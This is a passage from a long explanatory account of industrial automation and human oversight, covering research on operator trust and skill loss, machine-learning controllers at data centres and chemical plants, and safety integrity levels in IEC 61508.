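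In the paper, Bainbridge argues from other researchers' studies and a few anecdotes. In one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since operators who have it know they can take over. The operators may also have been bored or have distrusted the controls.

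### A picture that takes time to build

Bainbridge's study of steel furnaces supports the part of her argument about awareness. *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* reports that the people sharing out electricity among five furnaces made only nine or ten adjustments an hour. Recordings of them thinking aloud show what they did between adjustments.

While power use was within limits, an experienced operator reviewed the furnaces one by one. She noted what stage each had reached, what would come next and how that would affect total power use. If a coming change would push the total over the limit, she decided in advance which furnace's power to cut. Later, she often relied on her memory of this review instead of reading the panel again. Bainbridge called these remembered facts and predictions the operator's "mental picture" of the process.

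When power use went off target, an experienced operator first considered whether a change she already expected would correct it. Beginners had no such predictions and simply reacted to each error. They also went through the furnaces in alphabetical order, while experienced operators grouped those at the same stage.

Even experienced operators sometimes lost track of the plant's current state. They might plan a cut in power, fail to revise the plan when another furnace changed stage, and make the cut when it was no longer needed. They also did not watch the power readings continuously, so they could miss a large change until they had finished thinking about a furnace. However, measures of power control showed little difference between operators and students. There may have been too few adjustments to reveal a difference in skill.

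In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge applied this to emergencies. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer has no such preparation. British nuclear plants should be able to run without their operators for about 30 minutes, which happens to be roughly as long as the manual operators took to prepare.

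### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge's advice depended on how fast a failure develops. If it develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators can practise a few standard responses until they become habit, which gives them time to think. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, operators can work out what has happened before shutting it down.

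Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills by running the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if that was impossible, by practising on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then kept them in the plant for their intelligence. The most successful automatic plants might need to spend the most on training, because their operators had the least practice.

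She also wanted computers to make decisions by methods and at a speed that operators could follow, even if this was less efficient. Many of the predictive controllers that refineries were starting to use did not meet this condition. A controller that adjusts dozens of quantities every minute is useful largely because no operator could do the same.

Keeping the computer in operating-guide mode would not avoid these problems. According to Bainbridge, people react more slowly when they follow advice than when they work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. If the operator only copies "183 °C" from the screen to the dial, a machine could do it more reliably. If she also works out the answer herself, checking the advice adds to her work. In one study that Bainbridge cites, this extra work made performance worse with a computer's help than without it.

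### Trust in a simulated dairy

John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study when operators choose to let a computer run the process. A pasteuriser has to heat a liquid enough to make it safe without burning it. Participants could leave each of three controllers on automatic or take over by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own ability. Lee and Moray introduced faults to see how the ratings and choices changed.

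*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments of this kind, parts of which Lee and Moray also published in 1992 and 1994. When a fault appeared, participants lost trust gradually, and the effect lasted over several trials. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence, each person's general bias and their previous use of automatic control accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much they used the three controllers. Including previous use makes these figures less impressive, because people tend to keep doing what they were doing.

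Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned these findings into a set of equations. Leaving out random variation, and assuming that the operator can see exactly how well the automation is performing, her trust changes like this:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × performance of the automation

Here s determines how quickly she changes her mind. Her self-confidence follows the same rule, based on her own performance. She switches to manual when her self-confidence exceeds her trust by more than a threshold, and back to automatic when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by the same amount. Gao and Lee set s to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.27.

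Suppose the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6 and her trust starts at 0.9. A fault then cuts the automation's performance from 0.9 to 0.2, and an engineer repairs the fault after three reviews.

| Review | Performance of the automation | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Mode she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Automatic |
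| 2 | 0.2 | 0.38 | −0.22 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.31 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.59 | −0.01 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.22 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.26 | Manual |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.28 | Automatic |

The operator in this example relies on faulty automation for two reviews longer than she should, then runs the plant by hand for four reviews when the computer could run it better. She can see that the repair worked even while the automation is off. But many controllers have to be on for an operator to see how well they work, so an operator who has switched one off may have only her earlier opinion to rely on. This could help explain why refinery operators left predictive controllers off for a whole shift.

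Gao and Lee compared their model with an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Participants usually spent a whole trial in one mode, and the threshold in the model reproduces this. Some heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and others heard meaningless noise. Trust followed the faults more closely in the first group. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in use, but Gao and Lee had chosen some of its values to fit the same data.

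In another pasteuriser study, Muir and Moray found that people used automation more and monitored it less when they trusted it. Lee's participants also monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. This is reasonable, because an operator with several things to watch should spend the most time on the least reliable one. But it means that a controller that has worked well for a year gets the least attention when it fails, as Bainbridge had predicted.

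The results also depend on who takes part. When researchers repeated Muir and Moray's study with undergraduates, the students used automatic control more than manual, unlike the original participants. Muir and Moray had concluded that people's trust rests at first on faith and only later on the machine's dependability, but in the repeat study dependability mattered most from the beginning.

### Taking over after a failure

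Other experiments measured what happened when automation stopped. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the program failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. The researchers thought this was most likely because participants had been taking in information passively instead of working with it. People who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness of the situation.

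Kaber and Endsley looked more closely at which tasks people should keep. Their 1997 paper seems to describe the same experiment as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before they reached the centre. There were too many boxes to clear them all, so the students had to plan which to clear first. The experiment compared ten ways of sharing the work with a computer, which could help plan, choose or carry out the actions.

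Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the computer stopped helping three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

The students cleared the most boxes when the computer helped carry out their own plans, but they recovered worst from failures when they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were thinking about future boxes and not paying attention to the present ones. An operator who enters a series of set points for the afternoon could have the same problem.

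The answers about awareness fit Bainbridge's argument less well. Students understood their priorities and progress better when the computer did at least some of the choosing, even under full automation, than when they did everything by hand. With fewer decisions to make, they had more time to look at the screen. Giving a decision to a computer can therefore improve an overloaded person's understanding.

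In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work during normal operation, but they lost awareness of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. An experiment with a simplified process-control simulation found the same trade-off between normal operation and faults.

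These experiments are better evidence about attention than about skill. A student who learned the task that morning has no long-practised skill to lose, and cannot lose much in a ten-minute trial. Students whose computer fails three times in ten minutes learn to expect failures, whereas Phister had expected operators to take over only once every couple of months. Both differences probably make taking over look easier in the laboratory than it is in a plant, but students also have no colleagues, no procedures and little training, which makes it look harder.

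### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators, who carried out realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected trade-off between normal operation and failures.

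Jamieson and Skraaning had been losing confidence in the idea for some time. The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway, had been studying operators and automation in its simulator since 1997. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes "four studies on the road to disillusionment".

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis. They objected that if a higher degree of automation (DOA) makes no difference to normal operation, an experiment cannot show whether automation's benefits come with worse performance in a failure. They accepted that the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and explained that few such data existed in 2013.

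Experiments with professionals are also hard to interpret because so few licensed operators are available. Suppose crews handle a fault correctly 80 per cent of the time with little automation and 60 per cent with a lot. If ten crews try each version, there is a 22 per cent chance that the crews with a lot of automation will do at least as well as the others, so the experiment could miss a large and dangerous difference. In many of the remaining cases, the observed difference would be too small to rule out luck.

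Students are easier to recruit than operators, but testing more of them does not make a simple task more like running a power station. The US nuclear regulator (NRC) collects data from students, operators and operators' training sessions, and acknowledges that each source has weaknesses. *Novices as models of expert operators* comes from the NRC's own test facility, which was set up partly to compare students with operators.

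The Halden result is a good reason not to assume that every increase in automation at a refinery or power station makes operators worse in an emergency. Trained crews with alarms and procedures may be able to compensate. But the result does not show that they always will, and a simulator session cannot show what happens to their skills over ten years. Operators in a simulator also know that something is likely to go wrong, so they have much less trouble staying alert.

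The same researchers tested a common remedy, showing operators what the automation is doing. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that this helped when the automation controlled individual components. In a further experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure, they found no benefit. Better displays may therefore help least with automation that takes over most of the operator's work.

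### Accepting a computer's decision

Operators can also rely on a computer too little. Wiczorek and Meyer point out in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* that people often underuse alarm systems, so the person and the alarm together can be worse at telling real problems from false ones than the alarm alone. One explanation is that people overestimate their own ability. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* refers to a small body of research suggesting that when people can turn automation on and off, trust and self-confidence affect their choice but the automation's accuracy does not.

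Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied a similar reluctance in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a person, often themselves. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

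The same researchers reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants predicted pupils' test scores, and those allowed to change a forecast by two percentile points were almost as willing to use the model as those allowed to change it by ten.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from other people. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told the same number came from other people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's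 advice less weight than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes and most were not experts. Plant operators are more like Dietvorst's participants, who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Logg's professionals, who were experts. Both comparisons suggest that operators will resist a controller that performs better than they do but sometimes makes visible mistakes.

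Forecasting differs from running a plant in other ways. A forecaster soon learns the right answer and can compare scores. If an operator overrides a change to 183 °C, she never finds out what 183 °C would have earned. She also must deal with the consequences of a bad decision, while a participant in a forecasting experiment loses only a small bonus. She may have information the program lacks, such as the state of the fouled cooler, so refusing to follow the program is not necessarily a bias.

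The finding about small adjustments probably carries over better. Refinery operators who can set a predictive controller's limits have this kind of control, and it may make them more willing to leave the controller on. But they aren't restricted to the equivalent of two percentile points, and the operators Boder met had tightened so many limits that the optimiser had almost nothing left to do.

### Skill after months with an AI adviser

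Some of the most direct recent evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The program marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them, much as an operator does in operating-guide mode.

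The researchers looked only at examinations done without the program. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the centres introduced the program and in 22.4 per cent in the months afterwards. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so poor training is unlikely to explain the fall. The study was not a randomised trial, and differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of it.

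Also in 2025, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work, and those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. Lee measured the same two attitudes in the pasteuriser studies, and the first result resembles Muir and Moray's finding that people check trusted automation less. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of how hard they had thought, while the pasteuriser studies recorded what operators did.

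## 2016 to 2026: controllers that learn, and AI that only advises

In 2016 Google began using a machine-learning program to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and staff decided whether to follow them. By August 2018 the program was changing the settings itself under staff supervision. Chemical and gas companies have since let machine-learning programs run parts of their plants, while other companies have installed AI that only advises, as the plant computers of the 1950s did.

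### Google's data centres

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the program's recommendations cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40 per cent. DeepMind, the AI company that developed the program with Google, announced the same figure.

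*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains why Google removed the manual step. The operators had learned from the program, for example that spreading the cooling over more machines was better. But carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without that work.

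The new version made a decision every five minutes, or 96 times in an eight-hour shift. Monsanto's computer at Luling had made 60. Each decision had four steps:

1. The program collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect temperatures and energy use.
3. The program discarded combinations that would break the operators' limits or whose effects it could not predict confidently, and chose the one that would use the least energy.
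4. The data centre's own control system checked the choice against a separate set of limits and carried it out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including the confidence test and the double check of the limits. The program and the data centre communicated continuously, and a monitor checked for broken limits. If it found one, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. The ordinary control rules remained as a fallback, and operators could override the program at any time.

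When direct control began, the cooling systems used 12 per cent less electricity per unit of cooling than they had before AI control. Nine months later, the reduction was about 30 per cent. Google had set narrow limits, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. The 40 per cent figure for the advisory version may have used a different baseline, so the figures do not show that advice saved more than direct control. All these figures come from the companies that built the program, and Gamble and Gao do not explain how they separated its effect from the effects of weather or other changes.

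The method resembles model predictive control because the program forecasts, chooses within limits and then recalculates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore does not count Google's system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a control rule from trials scored by a reward. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe their own program as similar to Google's but do call it reinforcement learning.

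### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo's team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that supplies building controls. They tested their program on chillers (large refrigerating machines) at two sites. The chillers at one site cooled several university buildings, and those at the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Fixed rules had previously determined the settings.

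Choosing settings involves trade-offs that simple rules handle crudely. For instance, a cooling tower can use more power to produce colder water, which reduces the power the chiller needs. The best balance depends on the weather, the demand for cooling and the number of machines running.

The team had no accurate simulator of either site, so the program had to learn from the buildings, which supplied only about 300 sets of readings a day. There were far more records from operation under the fixed rules, but they were of little use. The rules had kept many settings the same, so the program could not learn from those records what changing them would do. At first it ignored the settings and based its predictions on other factors, such as the weather and the load. Phister's engineers had faced a similar difficulty with old log sheets in the 1950s.

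The engineers limited which readings each prediction could use and trained the program only on data from periods when it was in control. They also tested whether it had learned relationships that experts knew to be true. For example, when the building needed little cooling, the program should predict that switching from two chillers to one would save energy.

Every five minutes the program considered up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks each predicted the results over the next 15 minutes. The program averaged their forecasts and added a safety margin equal to the standard deviation, a measure of how much the forecasts differed. Suppose the water must not exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C):

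| | Average forecast | Standard deviation | Forecast plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination A | 44.5 °F | 0.3 °F | 44.8 °F | Allowed |
| Combination B | 44.2 °F | 1.0 °F | 45.2 °F | Discarded |

The program discards B, even though its average forecast is cooler, because the networks' forecasts for it differ too much. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for differences between the forecasts. In 5 per cent of its decisions, it favoured promising combinations with uncertain forecasts, to learn from the result. Westinghouse's Opcon had also experimented on working plants in the 1950s, but it had no forecast to rule out bad trials.

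The staff wrote 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the readings. The program could always keep a setting within its limit, such as a maximum chiller temperature, but it could only try to do the same for a reading, because the weather or a bad forecast might push the reading past its limit. Building managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but had never had to list them all in mathematical form. Some of their limits conflicted and left the program with no permitted action. Others were so tight that they ruled out actions the plant was already taking under the fixed rules, and the team relaxed them.

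An operator had to turn a switch before the program could control anything. Control returned to the fixed rules automatically if the program broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or could not find a permitted action. Trane and the developers could each switch it off by hand, and after that Trane had to switch it back on. Engineers wrote separate rules for the number of chillers to run, instead of leaving the choice to the program, because switching a chiller on or off committed the building for two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

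To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the program and the fixed rules for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. The program used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site. Readings went outside their limits about as often under the program as under the fixed rules.

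This is much better evidence than a comparison with the previous year, although the people who ran the trials had built or supplied the equipment. Trane had tuned the fixed rules beforehand, so the program was compared with better rules than an average building would have. However, both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons. The program saved less when the weather was hot and the machines were near full capacity, so savings over a whole year could be different. The survey describes the trials as field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

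The program also learned to compensate for badly calibrated sensors. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main pipe, so the program set the chiller to 47 °F to get a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. That saved energy without breaking the limit. But the program had learned only how much the sensors' readings differed, not which sensor was right, so if the one in the main pipe was faulty, the water was too warm.

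### Training a controller in a simulator

In these buildings, most bad decisions would have wasted electricity or made people uncomfortable. A program that experimented on a chemical plant could spoil the product or create a hazard, so engineers usually trained such programs in a simulator first.

Suppose the steam-heated reactor is at 178 °C, its set point is 180 °C, and the heating coil goes on warming it for a while after the steam valve moves. At each reading, the simulator deducts one point for every degree of error. The program tries different amounts of extra steam and adds up the rewards over two readings:

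| Extra steam | First reading | Second reading | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 °C | 178 °C | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| 1 tonne | 179 °C | 180 °C | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 2 tonnes | 180 °C | 182 °C | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Two tonnes of steam give the better result at the first reading, but one tonne gives the better total. After many trials with different starting temperatures, feeds and weather, the program has a rule for choosing how much steam to use from the current readings. It does most of its calculation in advance, whereas a predictive controller works out a new plan at every interval.

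The result depends on how engineers define the reward. If they also deduct 2 points for each tonne of steam, the totals become −4, −3 and −6, and one tonne is still best. If they deduct 4 points, the totals are −4, −5 and −10, and the program learns to leave the reactor too cold. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, who helped develop a method of this kind for chemical plants, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. Wiener made much the same point in 1960 with his example of a bottle factory.

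The program also learns any mistakes in the simulator. If the simulated coil cools too quickly, the program will use too much steam on the real reactor. Engineers can look for such errors by comparing the program's choices with past records and live readings before they connect it. They can also set limits outside the program, such as a cap of 5 tonnes an hour on extra steam, and leave the protection system in place to shut the reactor down at 195 °C.

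### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, tested such a program at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi that belonged to JSR and later to ENEOS Materials. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. At one distillation column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. A sudden change in the weather could upset the balance. The staff had tried to automate the job with ordinary control loops and predictive control, but neither worked well enough.

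According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, the company chose this problem because it did not want to replace controllers that already worked. The project began in August 2020. Engineers trained the program on a simulator and checked how it would have responded to past problems recorded at the plant. They then gave it live readings and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. When its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it further.

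For the next six months, the program ran in operating-guide mode, in which operators reviewed its valve settings and entered by hand those they accepted. Phister had planned this kind of trial period in 1959, but he expected it to take only days or weeks. The engineers then let the program set the valves directly, which was in effect direct digital control. The program had to stay within fixed limits, and the existing alarms and safety equipment still worked. Operators could stop the program and return to normal control.

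Yokogawa (2022) reported that the program ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that all the product met the required standard. An operator adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have done so 3,360 times in that period. According to Control Global, nobody had to take over.

But some operators considered taking over. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators who asked whether they could stop the program. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Refinery operators had switched off predictive controllers for similar reasons. At Yokkaichi the operators asked for permission first, perhaps because they knew how much the trial mattered to the company. No one took over, which is therefore good evidence that the column stayed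 under control, but weaker evidence that the operators trusted the program. The staff say that operators later became comfortable with the program and learned new ways to run the column by watching it.

Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the program after almost a year of testing, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. The companies said the program used 40 per cent less steam to maintain the liquid level than the plant had used under manual control. This figure does not apply to the whole plant's steam use.

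Yokogawa's accounts of the program's upkeep are hard to reconcile. The company announced in 2023 that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. It later reported that a new version with better stability started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. If both accounts refer to the same shutdown, the program needed more upkeep than the announcement suggests.

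According to ENEOS Materials, by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years with no problems related to the model. It kept the liquid within 5 per cent of the target level, and the staff wanted to reduce that margin to about 2 per cent.

### Several programs at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Several reinforcement-learning programs, which the companies call agents, jointly control the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. In such a unit, an amine solution absorbs the gases, and steam heats the solution to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it. Too little circulation or heat leaves impurities in the product, while too much wastes energy.

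Yokogawa again trained the programs on a simulator. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that engineers tested the programs there under a wide range of disturbances and near the plant's limits. The companies then extended automatic control in three phases, one section of the unit at a time, and kept the existing safety functions.

The companies reported that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, and that operators intervened much less often. Yokogawa called these results initial and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. It did not say how long the comparison lasted or how many times operators intervened before and after. The fall in interventions may be a good sign that the programs ran the unit well, but operators would also have intervened less if they trusted the programs too much.

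### Borouge: handling abnormal situations

The programs at Yokkaichi and Fadhili mainly took over continuous adjustments. Honeywell wants its AI to help with abnormal situations too, which operators have usually had to handle themselves.

Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, tried Honeywell's system at its Ruwais complex in 2025. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reported in January that the companies had completed a proof of concept on a working plant. The results indicated the "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent, cut downtime by 20 per cent and lower operating costs by up to 15 per cent. These figures were estimates, not measured savings. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) gives the same figures, though its title suggests a finished installation.

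In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product as Experion Cognition. It makes recommendations and some automatic decisions, and is meant to detect a developing problem and act on the operator's behalf to help resolve it. Honeywell planned to start selling it in the third quarter. Borouge still planned to demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to extend it across Ruwais and to its other sites.

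The announcement does not say which decisions the system made without approval at Ruwais, how long it ran or whether operators cancelled any of its actions. The one performance figure it gives, a warning 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, comes from several pilots and measures forecasting, not how well the system responds to a problem it has forecast. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* calls the product a "digital companion" for operators, which sounds more like an adviser than an autonomous control room.

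Honeywell also argues that the system will let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. That would help companies whose skilled operators are retiring. But if the system fails during an emergency, the inexperienced operator will have to take over, which is the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

### Evonik's dashboard

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical business, uses AI in operating-guide mode at its plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One of its processes separates 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. The separation uses a lot of energy, and operators typically leave a safety margin to make sure the product is pure enough.

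A conventional simulation can find a more economical setting but may take hours, by which time the raw material may have changed. Evonik therefore ran more than a million simulations in advance and trained AI models to reproduce the results within seconds. It calls these "grey-box" models because they combine known physics and chemistry with learned patterns. The simulations cover conditions that the plant has rarely or never experienced, so the models have more to learn from than operating records alone. Evonik first checked the simulation against real operating data, but any remaining errors could carry over to the models.

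A dashboard shows the recommended settings, and the operator makes the final decision. According to Chemical Processing, average daily steam consumption fell by 6 per cent after Evonik introduced the dashboard in late 2024, while the product stayed within its specifications. Evonik also reports that carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8 per cent, and its team sees potential for long-term savings of 9 to 18 per cent. The 6 per cent figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the staff may have had other reasons to save steam because energy prices had risen sharply.

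Bainbridge's objection applies here, since an operator cannot repeat a million simulations to check the recommendation. The operator can still compare it with facts the model may not include, such as that a pump is due for repair.

### Warnings before the alarm

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant forecasts alarms and leaves the response to the operator. Honeywell began selling it in March 2026, after pilot tests at the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies (Honeywell, 2026). One test was at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, the Texas city where Texaco's computer began changing set points in 1959.

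The Port Arthur pilot covers a delayed coking unit, which heats the heaviest part of the oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. BIC Magazine reports that the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. That much warning could give an operator time to reduce the feed or send someone to look at a pump.

Five successful forecasts show that the assistant can be useful, but not how often it is wrong. The missing figures are the number of events it failed to forecast and the number of warnings that came to nothing. False warnings matter because serious events are rare. Suppose one occurs in every 1,000 ten-minute periods, or about once a week. The assistant forecasts 90 per cent of these events and gives a false warning in 1 per cent of the other periods. Over 100,000 periods, or nearly two years, it would produce:

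- 90 correct warnings of the 100 real events;
- 999 false warnings from the 99,900 other periods.

Only 8 per cent of the assistant's warnings would be correct. That may be acceptable if an operator can check each one in a minute, since there would be only one or two a day. If the assistant cut the feed automatically at every warning, it would disturb the unit more than ten times for every real event.

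### Language models in the control room

The assistant also uses language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to read and write. It collects knowledge specific to the site and uses these models to analyse the information and warn operators, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* describes Honeywell's demonstration of an assistant that operators can talk to. It assesses the plant's condition and how serious a problem is, then offers guidance.

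An operator facing dozens of alarms might find a short explanation more helpful than another number. At Three Mile Island, the operators had a written procedure they could have used to work out that the relief valve was open, but they did not apply it. An assistant that connected the pipe temperature with the right page might have helped. But a language model can write a convincing explanation that is wrong, and an operator with five minutes to act has little time to check it. Honeywell's published results include how early the warnings came but not how often the explanations were correct.

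Emerson, another maker of control systems, lets its AI agents for power and water plants go one step further and take action, but only when a person approves. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The agents run in the background and alert operators to problems. One looks for badly tuned control loops and sends its recommendations to engineers, which could help because bad tuning is an old reason for running loops by hand.

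### Why some systems stay advisers

Evonik and Honeywell say that people make the final decisions but do not explain in detail why. Evonik's arrangement may be temporary, because the company is developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically. Its longer-term aim is a production network that optimises itself. In 1959, Freilich reported similar plans among buyers of plant computers.

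The pressure to remove the operator also depends on how much work it takes to follow the advice. Google's operators asked for automatic control because following the advice was tiresome, and at Yokkaichi somebody had to adjust two valves four times an hour. A warning that comes once or twice a day creates much less pressure.

The systems that control equipment directly also have narrower tasks. Engineers at Yokkaichi could list the valves, measure the liquid level and test the program on thousands of ordinary situations. By contrast, a developing fault in a coking unit might have many causes, and fixing it might require someone to make a repair or turn a manual valve. There are few past examples of any one serious fault to learn from, and a simulator contains only the faults its designers thought of. Honeywell's plans for Borouge are therefore a bigger step than the controllers at Yokkaichi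 and Fadhili, although all three companies speak of autonomous operation.

It is also easier to give a program control when the plant can run safely without it. Google's data centres, the two buildings and the Yokkaichi column each had an ordinary control system or trained operators ready to take over. A program that responds to emergencies, however, may fail when there is no time for a backup to take over.

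A manager deciding whether to connect an advisory system to the plant would want to know how similar systems had failed, how often operators had overridden them and whether the operators had been right. The companies' accounts of the industrial systems at Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Ruwais include no independent evaluation, list of failures or log of overrides. Luo's team say that their program sometimes lost control of a building, but not how often. The closest thing to an override record is the phone calls at Yokkaichi, described in an interview on the vendor's website.

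Evonik could collect this information before it connects its dashboard to the plant, by recording each recommendation that an operator rejects and why. If the reason is a fouled cooler, the engineers have found a limit that the model lacks. When an operator rejects a setting only because it is unfamiliar, the engineers can try it under supervision and see whether it saves steam.

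## 1998 to 2026: written rules on which decisions a machine may take

Evonik can choose when to connect its dashboard to the plant, but companies have less freedom with equipment that prevents explosions. Since 1998, international standards have specified how reliable an automatic shutdown must be. Later rules for AI mostly concern the people who supervise it.

### Safety integrity levels

In 1998 the International Electrotechnical Commission published the first parts of IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety equipment in any industry. IEC 61511, from 2003, adapts it for refineries, chemical works and similar plants. Both standards rate safety functions, such as the one in the steam-heated reactor, where a sensor, electronics and a valve cut off the steam at 195 °C.

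A function that acts only in emergencies has a safety integrity level (SIL) based on its average probability of failing when needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives these bands:

| Level | Average probability of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
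| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The failures that matter most are dangerous and undetected. A steam valve that has seized open is an example, because it looks normal until someone tries to close it. Suppose the reactor's shutdown function has 2 such failures per million hours, and technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the chance that it has failed is close to zero. Just before the next, it is 0.000002 × 8,760, or about 0.0175. The average is half of that:

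0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

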